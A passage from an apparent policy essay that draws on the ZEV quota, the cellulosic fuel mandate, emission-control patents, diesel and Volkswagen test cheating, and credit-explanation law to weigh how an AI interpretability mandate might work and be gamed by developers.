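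Although the quota named no technology, Eisler (2021), in *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle*, argues that it implied the battery car, the most practical zero-emission vehicle of the day. The car's parts aged at very different rates. At the 1990 hearings, as Eisler recounts, the battery expert Andrew Wortman cited a federal study of electric cars with standard lead-acid batteries. Owners would have to replace the batteries every 15 months for $3,000 to $4,000, or $2,400 to $3,200 a year. A petrol car driven 12,000 miles a year at 25 miles per gallon used about $600 of petrol. CARB knew about this main obstacle from the start and bet that batteries would improve enough within eight years.

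They did not, and CARB repeatedly changed the rule. CARB had written the quota itself, so its board could vote to relax it without the proof of good faith that the Clean Air Act required.

- In 1996 it cancelled the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 per cent for 2003.
- In November 1998 it let some cars with measurable exhaust emissions earn partial credit towards the 10 per cent, a change that Salon, Sperling and Friedman (1999), in *California’s Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program*, examined.
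- In 2001 it revised the rule again, but a lawsuit led to an injunction that stopped it from enforcing the new version for the 2003 and 2004 model years.
- In 2003 it brought the rule closer to what the technology could do, which ended the litigation, and it made further changes in 2008.
- In 2012 it adopted a programme that required electric-drive vehicles to exceed 10 per cent of sales by 2025, according to the chronology in TransportPolicy.net's *California: ZEV*.

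Carmakers thus got 22 more years to reach a share that the original rule had demanded for 2003.

According to DieselNet's *USA*, a car qualifies only if it emits no pollutant or greenhouse gas from its exhaust in any mode of operation. Few legal tests are as definite, but this one gave no credit for improvements short of zero. Making every new car 20 per cent cleaner cuts their combined exhaust by twice as much as replacing a tenth of them with electric cars, yet it would have counted for nothing under the 1990 rule. An interpretability test that a model could only pass or fail might similarly give no credit for a method that caught half of all hidden flaws.

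Bedsworth and Taylor (2007), in *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program*, found that the quota had helped put thousands of extremely clean cars on the road, but by very different means from those its creators intended. They thought a technology-neutral programme might work better, such as one supporting significant step-by-step advances in conventional cars. The Public Policy Institute of California, which published the study, added that the repeated changes had left companies unsure of demand and might have slowed innovation. This is plausible, since a battery company planning to open a factory in 1998 would have lost its guaranteed customers two years before the opening.

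However, the study came out before electric cars became common. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up about a quarter of new cars sold in California in 2023. The quota had mostly failed at its original purpose by 2007, but judging by 2023 sales, it may have been right and some 15 or 20 years early.

California's contribution to that later success is uncertain. Lithium-ion batteries, which solved much of the problem, first reached the market in the 1990s in camcorders and other portable electronics, and car regulation did not cause that. Legal Planet's *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution* (2023) reports that the state's auditor criticised CARB in 2021 for doing too little to measure what each of its transport programmes achieved. *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies* (Sierzchula and Nemet, 2015) points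 out that such rules are also hard to evaluate before products reach the market, especially if the technology is radically new.

The electric-car quota's clearest contribution was financial. Carmakers that fell short of their quota could buy credits from those with a surplus. Tesla, which sold only electric cars, made more than $500 million from such sales after 2009, according to Capital & Main. Fiat Chrysler bought many of the credits. This credit trading closely resembles Breitscheidel and Gersbach's scheme of taxes and subsidies. It also created a company with a strong interest in keeping the rule. In 1996, none of the carmakers bound by the quota had a comparable interest in defending it. *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation* (Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert, 2015) examines innovation and political influence together because carmakers used both, in a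 changing mix, between 1990 and 2013.

### Washington against California

California could set the quota only because of an exception in federal law. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but it directs the EPA to waive the bar for California unless one of three grounds for refusal applies. Other states may then copy California's rules. According to Grist, states that used them accounted for 40 per cent of new car sales in 2022, which gives carmakers a strong financial reason to comply.

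The exception also gave the federal government a way to attack the quota. In 2019 the EPA withdrew the waiver it had granted in 2013, but later restored it. In 2025 Congress passed resolutions against three newer waivers, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. President Trump signed them on 12 June. California sued, and Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that day reaffirming the state's commitment to cutting emissions, as CARB's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation* records.

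A year later the EPA tried to expose four older waivers to the same treatment by reclassifying them as "rules," which Congress can overturn by a simple resolution. A federal judge blocked this on 2 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* (2026), and both disputes are still in the courts. For now California is still enforcing its previous standards, which may keep carmakers from going backwards but will not force further progress.

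A state that adopted an interpretability mandate could face similar opposition. A developer deciding whether to invest would have to estimate how likely the state was to enforce its deadline and how likely the federal government was to let it.

### Cellulosic fuel

Most American ethanol comes from maize, whose starch breaks down easily into sugar. Cellulosic fuel comes from tough plant material, such as stalks and switchgrass, which does not compete directly with food. In 2007, when nobody was producing cellulosic fuel on a commercial scale, Congress ordered refiners and importers to buy 100 million gallons in 2010, 250 million in 2011 and 500 million in 2012, rising to 16 billion in 2022.

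Congress expected shortfalls, so it required the EPA to forecast each year's production by the previous November, with the help of an estimate from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. If the forecast was below the statutory volume, the EPA had to lower the requirement to the forecast amount. The figures below, in millions of gallons, come from the D.C. Circuit's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

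| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume in the statute | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| EIA forecast | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA forecast | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Actual production | 0 | 0 | Not given in the ruling |

(The statute counts fuel by its energy content compared with ethanol, so the first row uses a slightly different unit. The EPA's forecast for 2012 was 10.45 million gallons in that unit, or about 2 per cent of the statutory volume.)

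The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, challenged the EPA's 2012 forecast. The EPA had admitted that it wanted the forecast to promote growth in the cellulosic-fuel industry as well as to predict output. It also relied on the dates when plant owners expected to start production, whereas the EIA assumed that a new plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year. For a plant with a capacity of 20 million gallons a year that is expected to open on 1 July, a forecast based on the opening date could reach 10 million gallons, while the EIA's rule gives 5 million, and both are too high if the plant opens late.

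The court accepted that the EPA could use information from plant owners, since hardly anyone else had any. But it struck down the forecast because the EPA had not taken "neutral aim at accuracy." The law required a prediction of what would happen, and the EPA had deliberately chosen to err on the high side. Refiners then had to pay for fuel that did not exist. They could carry a shortfall into the next year, but that was little help when production was zero in both years.

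The EPA defended its forecast as a way of forcing technology. The court replied that it had upheld such rules when the regulated industry could develop the technology itself, whereas here the EPA was pressing refiners to buy something that other companies had to invent. It summarised the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The refiners stood to lose profit, but they could hardly have improved the chance of success by spending more. The court perhaps exaggerated when it said refiners could not even contribute to the industry's growth, since Shell and BP both invested in cellulosic ventures, but an ordinary refiner had no particular expertise in breaking down cellulose.

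The ruling still left refiners subject to the 2012 requirement for advanced biofuels as a whole. The EPA had kept that requirement because it thought imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could fill the gap of about 490 million gallons. The court allowed this because companies already knew how to make those fuels and mainly lacked a market. The broad category therefore let existing fuels take the place of the new one. If an AI law required "safety evidence" in general, developers could likewise meet most of the requirement with the behavioural tests they already run.

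### Why the fuel did not arrive

The chemistry of cellulosic ethanol is simple on paper. Water and enzymes split cellulose into glucose, and yeast turns the glucose into ethanol:

C₆H₁₀O₅ + H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2C₂H₅OH + 2CO₂,

where the first formula is one link in the long cellulose chain. But the chains lie packed together in the plant's cell walls, and lignin, the substance that makes wood rigid, keeps enzymes away from them. A plant must first cook the material or treat it with acid or another chemical. This adds to the cost and can create by-products that poison the yeast. Another large part of the cell wall breaks down into sugars that ordinary brewer's yeast cannot ferment.

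Laboratories had solved versions of each problem by 2007. Factories then had to solve them all at once, every day, with bales of straw that varied in moisture and contained dirt and stones, which clogged and wore out machinery. Engineers working on the catalytic converter, by contrast, already had a device that worked and mostly had to make it last. A regulator can therefore learn rather little from a successful experiment about when a technology will be ready for use. Success in a planted-flaw audit on a small model may be similarly weak evidence of readiness if the method becomes much more expensive or less reliable on a frontier model.

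Cellulosic fuel also had financial problems. In 2015 DuPont opened a plant in Iowa designed to produce 30 million gallons a year. The statute called for 3 billion gallons that year, or the output of 100 such plants, and for 16 billion in 2022, or more than 500. Investors had to commit money for a decade or more, but the EPA set the requirement one year at a time. The financial crisis of 2008 made lenders less willing to take such risks just when the first plants needed money. Most American petrol also contained no more than 10 per cent ethanol, and maize ethanol already supplied most of that. DuPont announced in 2017 that it was leaving the business.

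The EPA's power to lower the requirement also limited what producers could charge. Whenever it did so, it had to offer refiners credits that they could use instead of cellulosic fuel. The law set the price of a credit, before adjustment for inflation, at 25 cents a gallon or $3 minus the wholesale price of petrol, whichever was greater. If petrol cost $2.20, a credit cost 80 cents, so a refiner would pay at most about $3 for a gallon of cellulosic fuel, leaving aside its lower energy content and the value of other credits. A producer whose costs were $4 a gallon could not sell it at a profit, however much the statute required.

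The yearly waiver protected drivers from very expensive fuel, and producers still had a likely buyer for anything they could make at a reasonable price. But it turned a standard that Congress wrote to force new technology into one that mostly followed production. An AI law that automatically reduced its demands to whatever developers expected to achieve would have the same effect.

The EPA's forecast for 2013 was also too high, and the agency granted the oil industry's petitions to reconsider it. In 2014 the EPA decided that gas captured from landfills and similar sources could count as cellulosic fuel, and this gas has since made up most of the fuel used to meet the requirement. For 2022 the EPA cut the requirement from 16 billion gallons to 630 million, about 4 per cent of the original, and liquid fuel from grass and stalks supplied very little of the reduced amount.

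An interpretability mandate would avoid the oddest feature of the cellulosic rule, because AI developers would be better able to do the required work than refiners were. But if the missing idea had to come from a university, a developer, like a refiner, could do little more than fund outside researchers and wait.

| | Fuel economy (1975) | Electric-car quota (1990) | Cellulosic fuel (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
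| **Stretch** | Average mileage had to double in ten years, mostly with known methods | Prototypes existed, but batteries were too expensive and wore out quickly | Laboratory methods existed, but no commercial production |
| **Measurability** | Good for each vehicle, though companies could reclassify cars as trucks | Very good, but at first gave no credit for anything short of zero | Good for volumes sold, poor for forecasts of production |
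| **Relief valve** | NHTSA could lower the target; small fines, cut to zero in 2025 | CARB could rewrite its own rule; Washington could challenge its authority | Automatic yearly reduction to forecast production, plus credits at a capped price |
| **Outcome** | Nearly met on time, then relaxed, frozen, tightened and weakened again | First quotas cancelled; electric cars became common about two decades later | No output in 2010 or 2011; landfill gas later supplied most of a much smaller requirement |

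## Patents and road tests: measured innovation and measured gaming

Carmakers made the catalytic converter practical after the Clean Air Act of 1970, but that timing does not prove that the law caused the invention. Researchers have tried to estimate the law's effect by counting patents. Others have measured cars on the road and found that they had improved less than official tests recorded.

### Patents on cleaner exhaust

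In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (2007), Lee, Veloso and Hounshell collected 2,098 US patents on car emission controls, all applied for by companies between 1970 and 1998. The patent office spreads such inventions over many categories, some of which also contain catalysts for power stations. They therefore searched by keyword as well as by category, and read the abstracts to remove irrelevant patents.

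Patent applications rose steeply in the early 1970s and began to fall in the middle of the decade. They stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, then rose again. The two increases coincide with the 1970 Act and with amendments in 1990 that required further large cuts in hydrocarbon and nitrogen oxide emissions by 1994.

To test the connection, the researchers used the estimated cost of a new car's emission controls as a measure of how strict the rules were. In simplified form, their model is

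expected patents = exp(*a* + *b* × cost of controls a year earlier + *c* × all car patents),

where *a* and *b* can differ between seven periods. The last term allows for a general boom in car research. The estimate of *b* was positive and statistically significant only for 1970–73 and 1990–93. Each extra unit of cost went with about 6 per cent more patents in the first of those periods and about 0.3 per cent more in the second.

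Lee and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that a stricter law induces more innovation, which seems too strong. Emission controls cost much less in the early 1970s, so an extra dollar was a larger proportional increase then. The researchers also assumed that the cost did not change between 1970 and 1972, which leaves very little variation for estimating its effect. Each value of *b* is estimated from only four or five years of data. The timing of the two increases is better evidence than the exact coefficients.

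Between 1978 and 1981 the relationship was slightly negative. The researchers think this may be because Congress postponed the limits in 1977. They also suggest that companies had already developed three-way catalysts by the mid-1970s but doubted that they could perfect them in time. If the postponement caused the decline, weakening the law prevented some research, but it may have had little effect if the main inventions already existed. Patent applications began to fall after the EPA granted its first suspensions but before Congress acted, so the data do not show which explanation is right.

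A companion study by Lee and colleagues gives more reason for caution. It estimates a single effect of compliance costs on emission patents for the whole period from 1968 to 1998, and that effect is not significant. The researchers attribute this to the 1980s, when the government added no new limits. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that the positive result depends on dividing the period into parts. Emission patents also closely followed car patents in general in this study, which they did not do in the other one.

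The companion study also covers 6,357 patents on car safety. Higher compliance costs were associated with more patents on airbags but not on seat belts. Yet General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 before it gave up, and airbags did not return until the late 1980s. A rule can produce many patents years before a widely used product. An interpretability mandate might likewise produce hundreds of papers and patents but no method that regulators could rely on.

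### Who did the inventing

Component suppliers accounted for about 55 per cent of the emission patents. Suppliers and carmakers both applied for more patents when the rules became stricter, even though the law bound only the carmakers. Lee, Veloso and colleagues combined patents with interviews and engineering papers in *Forcing technological change* (2010), and found that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s but that carmakers gradually took over. Similarly, an interpretability mandate might create a market for specialist companies at first, and developers might bring the work in-house once they knew which methods mattered.

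The patent studies also test economist Michael Porter's hypothesis about regulation. Its strong form holds that well-designed environmental rules can prompt enough innovation to offset the cost of compliance and give domestic firms an advantage over foreign ones. Lee and colleagues found that, for six leading American companies, higher compliance costs went with more patents in the early 1970s, even after allowing for foreign companies' patenting. But the result was only weakly significant and disappeared when they used a three-year average of costs. They found no such advantage in the 1990s.

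Even a clear increase in patents would not show that companies did more research overall. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the work on emissions may have displaced other research. Suppose an AI company has 100 safety researchers, 20 of them in interpretability, and a mandate leads it to move 40 more into that field. The number of interpretability researchers triples, but the company still has 100 safety researchers, and fewer of them work on other problems, such as defences against misuse. Whether the public is safer depends on what the 40 were doing before.

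### What would have happened anyway

Patent counts miss inventions that companies keep secret and research that fails. They also give a major breakthrough the same weight as a trivial improvement. Grover, in *Knowledge in pollution-saving technological change*, asks why a few inventions for controlling car pollution influenced later technology far more than the rest, most of which had very little influence. If one patent in 50 matters, a rule may double the count by encouraging minor variations and still achieve almost nothing. A rule that produces one extra breakthrough may look like a failure because it barely changes the count.

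The Clean Air Act's effect on patenting is hard to isolate because every company selling cars in America faced the same limits at about the same time, so there was no unregulated group for comparison. Cheaper electronics and the carmakers' 1969 settlement with the Justice Department could also have led to more patents.

A study of China partly solves this problem. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Yiting Deng, Li Shu, Christopher Tang and Wei Wang examined the vehicle standards China adopted in 2016. They compared other cities with 117 that were under stricter orders to clean up their air. Those 117 cities produced more green patents, especially for electric and hybrid vehicles. Universities there worked on a broad range of technologies, including better petrol engines, while carmakers concentrated on hybrid and electric ones.

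A comparison like this removes growth that would have happened everywhere. If patents rose from 100 to 160 in the stricter cities and from 100 to 130 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 30 patents, not 60. This estimate is correct only if patents would otherwise have grown equally in both groups. They may not have, since the cities with the strictest orders may also have had more universities and car factories. The comparison is still stronger evidence than a national trend. A government could make a similar comparison possible by introducing an interpretability mandate for some uses of AI before others.

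*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) also found that regulation, and the anticipation of it, stimulated invention, in this case of technology for removing sulphur dioxide from power-station exhaust. Regulation did more than public spending on research, which counts somewhat against relying on grants alone. The study also suggests that an interpretability mandate could affect research before its deadline, or even before its adoption, if developers expected it to pass.

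The form of a rule affects what companies invent. The economist David Popp studied scrubbers, the devices that remove sulphur dioxide. While the law effectively required new power stations to install scrubbers, inventors made them cheaper to run but not much better at removing pollution. Removal improved after a 1990 law introduced tradeable permits, which rewarded power stations for each additional ton they removed. If an AI law required developers to run a particular interpretability test, they would have good reason to make the test cheaper but little reason to make it better at finding faults.

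### Better engines in bigger cars

A rule can also fail to direct progress towards its goal. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, used data on nearly every car and light truck model sold in America from 1980 to 2006 to separate technical progress from changes in size and power. For cars, his main estimate was roughly

ln(miles per gallon) = *T* − 0.42 ln(weight) − 0.26 ln(horsepower) − 0.05 ln(torque) + other features,

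where *T* is a separate number for each year. An increase in *T* means that a car with the same weight and power can go further on a gallon than before. The other numbers give the trade-offs. For example, a car with 10 per cent less horsepower goes about 2.6 per cent further on a gallon.

Knittel found that fuel economy rose by 15 per cent, but could have risen by nearly 60 per cent if weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels. According to MIT News' *The case of the missing gas mileage*, the average rose from about 23 miles per gallon to 27, when it could have reached 37. Over the same period, horsepower more than doubled and the average vehicle became 26 per cent heavier, which offset most of the potential gain.

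Engine technology therefore helped the climate much less than its progress alone would suggest, and fuel economy alone would have made it look as if innovation had nearly stopped. Similarly, AI developers could use a better understanding of their models to make them more capable or more obedient to paying customers, while leaving the dangers that motivated the law largely unchanged.

Knittel's estimates also suggest how quickly technology improves without a rising standard. Cars' efficiency, adjusted for size and power, improved by about 3.5 per cent a year while the fuel-economy standard was rising towards its 1985 level. It still improved by roughly 1.5 per cent a year from 1990 to 2006, when the standard for cars did not change. The rule cannot be credited with all of the difference, because petrol was also expensive in the early 1980s.

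When Knittel compared the two explanations, a 10 per cent increase in the car standard was associated with about 1.1 percentage points of extra progress that year, and a doubling of petrol prices with about 2.1. The petrol result was more reliable. For light trucks, he found no significant relationship between progress and the light-truck standard. He warns against reading too much into these results because they come from only 26 years of data, but they suggest that the rule had some effect and that customers' willingness to pay for efficiency had at least as much. Developers would probably put more effort into interpretability if customers also wanted models they could understand.

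### Engines that recognised the test

These fuel economy estimates rely on official test results, which regulated companies have a reason to make misleading. Srinivasan notes that many carmakers facing tough environmental rules turned out to be cheating on emission standards.

An early case involved lorries. Injecting fuel into a diesel engine slightly earlier saves fuel, but it makes combustion hotter, which produces more nitrogen oxides. In the 1990s American regulators tested heavy diesel engines on a fixed cycle with frequent changes of speed. The government alleged that seven manufacturers, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Detroit Diesel, had programmed engines to inject fuel early during steady motorway driving, which the test hardly covered. The engines passed the test but could emit up to three times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the motorway.

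The manufacturers settled in October 1998 in an agreement worth about $1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The civil penalty was $83 million for about 1.3 million engines, or $64 an engine. The companies had to spend most of the rest on cleaner engines and related projects. One of those projects paid engineers at West Virginia University to develop portable equipment for measuring emissions from a moving lorry.

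The same university later exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired the university's engineers to test three diesel cars on American roads. The group, which did not suspect cheating, hoped to show that diesels built for strict American limits were cleaner than European ones, and so persuade European governments that they could demand more.

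The engineers put analysers in the boot of each car, connected them to the exhaust pipe and drove through cities, over hills and along motorways. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both cars passed in the California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the limit was achievable on the road.

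In a laboratory emissions test, a car on rollers follows a published pattern of speeds for a set time while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the cars' software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls properly. On the road it cut them back, which saved fuel, reduced wear and let owners go longer between refills of the exhaust-cleaning fluid that some models used.

Volkswagen had been selling such cars in America since 2008, more than four years before anyone took these measurements. Proving the cause took over two more years. When the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update that December, but California retested them and found their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.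 It had installed the cheating software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and the affair has cost it more than $30 billion.

Regulators had run thousands of tests in the meantime, but more tests of the same kind would have given the same wrong result. European Commission scientists had reported in 2011 that diesel cars were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, but no regulator traced the difference to Volkswagen's software. Engineers on a small research contract eventually measured the cars on the road and found what official certification had missed. They could hire a Volkswagen and drive it without anyone's permission, whereas outsiders would need permission to examine the inside of most leading AI models.

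### When gaming pays

Let *C* be what it costs a company to make a product truly comply, *G* the cost of gaming the test instead, *d* the chance that someone detects the gaming, and *F* the resulting loss. A company that cares only about money will game the test if

*C* > *G* + *d*·*F*.

Suppose true compliance costs $300 a car, software that recognises the test costs $5, and detection would cost the company $2,000 a car. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, gaming the test has an expected cost of $205 a car, so the company cheats. If road checks raise the chance to 50 per cent, the expected cost rises to $1,005, so it complies.

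This calculation fits the conditions that made cheating attractive to diesel manufacturers. Cleaner engines used more fuel or needed more expensive equipment, which made *C* high. The test procedure was fixed and published, so programmers knew what the software had to recognise, which made *G* low. Nobody routinely checked vehicles in use, so *d* was low. A larger fine helps only if detection is reasonably likely. At a 1 per cent chance of detection, the penalty in this example would have to exceed $29,500 a car to deter gaming.

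Technology-forcing rules probably carry a greater risk of gaming than technology-following ones, because true compliance is expensive or impossible when the rule takes effect. If a developer has no method for detecting deception in its model, *C* is effectively unlimited, and the developer will be tempted to game any imperfect test it can learn to pass. A team may also game a test unintentionally if it tries 50 versions of a method and keeps the one with the best score, since this can select for quirks of the test.

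### Europe's laboratory gap

Much gaming is legal. European regulators used to measure fuel consumption on a gentle 20-minute laboratory cycle, and the rules let manufacturers pump up the tyres, remove optional equipment and choose a favourable temperature. These tricks carried no penalty, so *F* was close to zero.

The International Council on Clean Transportation compared the official figures with records from drivers, leasing companies and motoring magazines, eventually covering more than a million cars. In 2001, new cars produced about 8 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory. By the mid-2010s, they produced about 40 per cent more. Some difference is normal because drivers use air conditioning and accelerate harder than in the test, but driving habits are unlikely to have changed enough to explain the increase.

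The official average for new European cars fell from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 in 2015, a cut of 29 per cent. Adding the estimated gap between official and on-road emissions, 8 per cent in 2001 and 40 per cent in 2015, gives 184 and 168 grams, a cut of only 9 per cent. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

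The economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee used fuel records from Dutch drivers to measure the gap between cars' official and actual fuel use, and a model of the car market to estimate who benefits from gaming. Gaming misleads some buyers into choosing a car that uses more fuel than they expected. But it costs carmakers less than real improvement, and competition passes part of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. Under a wide range of assumptions, buyers gained overall, even when they believed the false figures, while the extra emissions harmed everyone else.

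Regulators therefore cannot rely on customers to expose gaming. If an AI developer gamed an interpretability test, its customers would get a new model sooner and perhaps more cheaply, and some might prefer not to know how it passed. The risk of a serious accident would fall mostly on other people.

Europe began to require on-road tests of new diesel and petrol models in September 2017. Engineers drive the car on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment attached, and the exact route and traffic vary. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later about 1.4 times. Many diesels designed before the road test emitted several times the limit in normal driving, and roadside measurements show that later ones are far cleaner. The technology was evidently available, and companies used it once it was difficult to pass the test without it.

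Official fuel consumption figures come from a laboratory test rather than the road test, and in 2017 Europe also introduced a longer and more realistic laboratory cycle. The International Council on Clean Transportation found from German drivers' records that the gap between official and real-world consumption fell to about 8 per cent for 2018 cars but had grown to 14 per cent by 2022. Carmakers also had a new reason to overstate emissions, because the European Union planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from a baseline measured on the new cycle, and a higher baseline would make those targets easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission found signs that some companies were declaring emissions higher than their own measurements.

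New European cars carry meters that record how much fuel they use. The first large set of readings, from cars registered in 2021, showed that petrol and diesel cars used about 20 per cent more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times their official figures, largely because their owners charged them less often than the test assumed.

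## Explanation duties already in law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and European data protection law entitles people to information about automated decisions. A company that cannot explain its model may therefore be unable to use it legally, so these duties are the existing rules most similar to an interpretability mandate. But they mostly apply to models far simpler than frontier systems, so they have probably worked better than a mandate would.

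### Reasons for refusing credit

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and amended it in 1976 to give refused applicants a right to specific reasons. Supporters expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. They also expected applicants to use the reasons to correct mistakes or improve their credit.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to name the main factors that its system actually scored, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see why they matter. The lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers credit scores themselves. According to *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (McBurnett, 2019), it requires disclosure of the key factors that lowered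 the score, normally no more than four, in order of importance.

In 1976, the duty to explain credit refusals was a technology-following standard. Loan officers could say why they had refused someone, and anyone could read the reasons off a scorecard, which adds up points for facts such as income and past defaults. The duty became technology-forcing only decades later, apparently without Congress having intended it, when lenders could use models that might predict defaults better but did not produce reasons for their predictions.

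The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Act, later confirmed that complex algorithms get no exemption. Under its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender could not use an algorithm that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and a "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defence. This was effectively an interpretability mandate for lending, although it only required explanations of individual decisions. In a note to the circular, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders would have to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible for the more opaque models.

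The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) says the bureau now issues guidance only when it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, and is cutting its enforcement to what statutes require. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final." The notice says much of the old guidance went beyond the law, but it identifies no error in this circular. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and applicants and other authorities can still enforce them. The penalty for an unexplained refusal is therefore unchanged, but lenders have less reason to expect it.

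In April 2026 the bureau also removed liability for disparate impact from Regulation B. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to give reasons among the rule's core changes. But lenders now have less reason to check their models for disparate impact, except in mortgage lending, where the Fair Housing Act still allows these claims, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

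From January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and to let them correct errors, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A bank can disclose the data without knowing how its model combined them, so this part of the law does less for interpretability than the federal duty to name the factors that mattered.

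### Networks built to give reasons

In an ordinary neural network, an input affects the output through many paths, some of which may raise the score while others lower it. Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, says in *How Neural Network Models Put Financial Services Within Reach* that such networks could not supply the required reasons until its data scientists learned to constrain them. It patented the method as NeuroDecision and introduced it to customers in March 2018 (Equifax, 2018).

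Equifax has a product to sell, but its patent filings support the link with the law. In *Optimizing Neural Networks For Risk Assessment*, Turner and McBurnett (2020) describe adjusting a network repeatedly until each input has a monotonic relationship with risk, so increasing an input always moves the score in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. They then use the network to produce "adverse action codes," the industry's name for the reasons a refused applicant receives. In *Explainable AI in practice*, Miller (2020) explains that the method eliminates paths with the wrong sign.

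A very small network shows how this produces a reason. Let *c* be the number of an applicant's debts that have gone to a collection agency, *u* the share of their card limit in use, and *a* the age of their oldest account in years, counted up to 20. Suppose the network has two hidden units,

*h*₁ = max(0, 10 − 3*c* − 5*u*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *a* − 2*c*),

and calculates

score = 400 + 20*h*₁ + 10*h*₂.

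Debts in collection reduce both hidden units, and both hidden units raise the score, so another such debt can never raise an applicant's score. The highest possible score is 800. An applicant with two debts in collection, 60 per cent of her card limit in use and an eight-year-old account gets *h*₁ = 1, *h*₂ = 4 and a score of 460. If the lender requires 600, it refuses her. To find the reasons for the refusal, the lender sets each input in turn to its best value, keeps the others unchanged, and calculates how many points she would gain.

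| Change | New score | Points lost to this factor |
|---|---|---|
| No debts in collection | 620 | 160 |
| Oldest account 20 years old | 580 | 120 |
| Nothing owed on cards | 520 | 60 |

The lender would tell her that the main reasons were the debts in collection, the short history of her accounts and her card balance, in that order. This ranking comes directly from the model used to refuse her, and it can vary between people in ways that are not possible with a simple scorecard. With a third debt in collection, she would gain only 20 points from clearing her cards, because *h*₁ would rise only from 0 to 1.

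In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021), McBurnett, Turner and colleagues tested this approach for Equifax against a simpler alternative. They built a NeuroDecision network with 30 inputs and approximated it with logistic regression, whose reasons are easy to calculate. Among people the network scored at 400, the approximation's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The reasons, or their order, differed for 95 per cent of consumers. For one person, none of the approximation's four reasons was among the network's top four. This is good evidence against explaining a credit model with a different model, though a better approximation might have matched the network more closely.

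They also compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained network and found that 99.79 per cent of the reasons differed in content or order. Such a high figure is unsurprising, because the two networks make different predictions, so accurate explanations of them should often differ, and with 56 inputs even a small change in order counts as a mismatch. More importantly, the unconstrained network gave people higher scores for having more money overdue, so an accurate list of its reasons would have been bad advice.

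Constraining a model reduces its accuracy if the true relationship is not monotonic. For example, people who never use a credit card might be riskier than people who use one a little, and a constrained model cannot represent that pattern. But the loss can be very small. Using data from 45,000 customers of a European lender, McBurnett and colleagues measured how well models ranked borrowers by risk, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. NeuroDecision, which is constrained, scored 0.421, and XGBoost, which is not, scored 0.424. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, NeuroDecision would rank the defaulter as riskier 71.05 per cent of the time, and XGBoost 71.2 per cent.

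Equifax was testing its own product and could have added a constrained version of XGBoost to the test. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024), a presentation about a regulatory trial in Spain, mentions this version. It is freely available, which makes the law easier to comply with, because lenders can meet the duty to explain without paying the patent holder.

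The duty to give reasons thus seems to have kept some opaque models out of American lending and encouraged a method that allowed lenders to use neural networks. It also allowed weak explanations. An essay published by the Federalist Society quotes the official interpretations of Regulation B, which do not require any one method for selecting reasons. Suppose the lender in the example compared the refused applicant with an average borrower, who has no debts in collection, uses half of their card limit and has an eight-year-old account. Her account history would disappear from the list and her card balance would lower her score by only 10 points, although both lists would describe the same model accurately.

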